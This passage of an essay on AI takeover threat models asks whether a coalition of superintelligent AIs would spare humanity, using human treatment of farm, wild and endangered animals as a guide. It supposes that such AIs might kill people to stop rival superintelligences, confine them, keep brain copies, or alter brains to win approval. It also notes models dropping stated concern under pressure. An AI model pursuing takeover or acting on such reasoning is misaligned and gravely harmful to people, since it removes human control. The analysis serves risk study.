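Coalition members that didn't care about people would prefer whatever arrangement used the fewest resources while still satisfying the member that did. By Greenblatt's estimates, that would be keeping digital copies of people's brains. One reader added that an AI could store such copies indefinitely and sell them to the widest range of aliens. Greenblatt answered that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources. He also expected AIs to spare people in large part out of respect for what they want, which would rule out copying those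 who regard it as death.

Greenblatt's answer depends on what kind of concern the AI systems have for people, and the evidence from how people treat animals isn't encouraging. Even pet owners, who probably come closest to the respect he has in mind, neuter their dogs and keep them on leads.

Soares suspects that even people who sincerely want to help other creatures would want to change them. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings who understand friendship, a change the fish might reasonably object to. If Soares is typical, a coalition member that cares about people might propose altering them, and the indifferent members would have no reason to oppose it.

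### What people can do that animals can't

People can say what they want, whereas a hen can't tell us whether she would accept an enriched cage. So a coalition of AI systems would lack one common excuse humans have for treating animals badly, that we don't know what they would prefer. Being able to speak would help people most if the coalition cared what they wanted but was unsure what that was. It would do little to change the mind of a coalition that didn't care, since many conquered peoples explained their wishes clearly and were ignored.

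AI systems also learn from human writing, nearly all of which treats human survival as important, whereas cows had no influence on how people learned to think. People feel less for a species the more distantly it is related to them, and AI systems are not related to us at all, but training on human writing might partly make up for that. Tests of current models give this idea mixed support. Their answers place a high value on human lives, but the models tested on farm and travel questions often dropped their stated concern for animals under mild pressure or during an ordinary task.

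Other differences make people's position worse. Soares argues that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI might kill people to prevent this. Hens pose no comparable threat to humans. The closest comparison is with dangerous animals, and people are much less tolerant of animals that hurt them. For example, Congress removed protection from wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains largely because of ranchers and hunters.

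This danger would be greatest during the takeover, when people might still resist successfully. A coalition that already held nearly all power could instead take away the data centres and chip factories and watch for attempts to rebuild them. That would take more effort than leaving people alone, but it wouldn't require killing anybody. So people's ability to resist probably raises the risk of death early on and of permanent confinement afterwards.

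### Which animals are the best comparison

Farm animals are the most common comparison and probably the worst. People keep hens because they want eggs every day, and every improvement in a hen's life makes the eggs more expensive for as long as the farm exists. Once machines could do all of people's work, a coalition would have no continuing use for people, and sparing them would mostly mean accepting one short delay.

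Livestock would be a good comparison if the coalition wanted something that only people could supply. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so a system might come to want approval for its own sake. It might then keep large numbers of people and alter their brains so that they approved of everything it did. Greenblatt considers this kind of outcome unlikely, and it makes up only part of the 4 percent chance he gives to extinction from systems that want to kill or alter people. One reader of his notes thought the AI would settle for crude simulated humans who praised it constantly. Another observed that a plush toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. If either is right, even an AI that wanted human approval would not need actual people.

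The fate of species on land that humans don't want is a better guide to the distant future. People would first have to survive until the coalition's industry had moved into space. After that, those on Earth would be living on land the coalition didn't want, as wild goats do on mountains too steep to plough. Humans' slight concern for other species has protected a great deal of such land, and reserves usually last once governments have created them.

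In the period that decides what happens to people, their position would most closely match that of a wild species in the way of a construction project. The builders have nothing against the animal and no use for it, but sparing it would cause a one-time delay when they want to build quickly. The strict US Endangered Species Act made a Californian county move a hospital to protect a fly, but Congress overrode the same law to finish a dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter.

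The darter survived anyway, partly because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers. This was much cheaper than stopping the dam, and it needed only a few people who cared and a government that let them act. Shelters could likewise keep people alive during an industrial expansion. But the biologists set out to save the species and moved only some of the fish. A coalition member with the same aim could preserve humanity by saving a few thousand people and letting the rest die.
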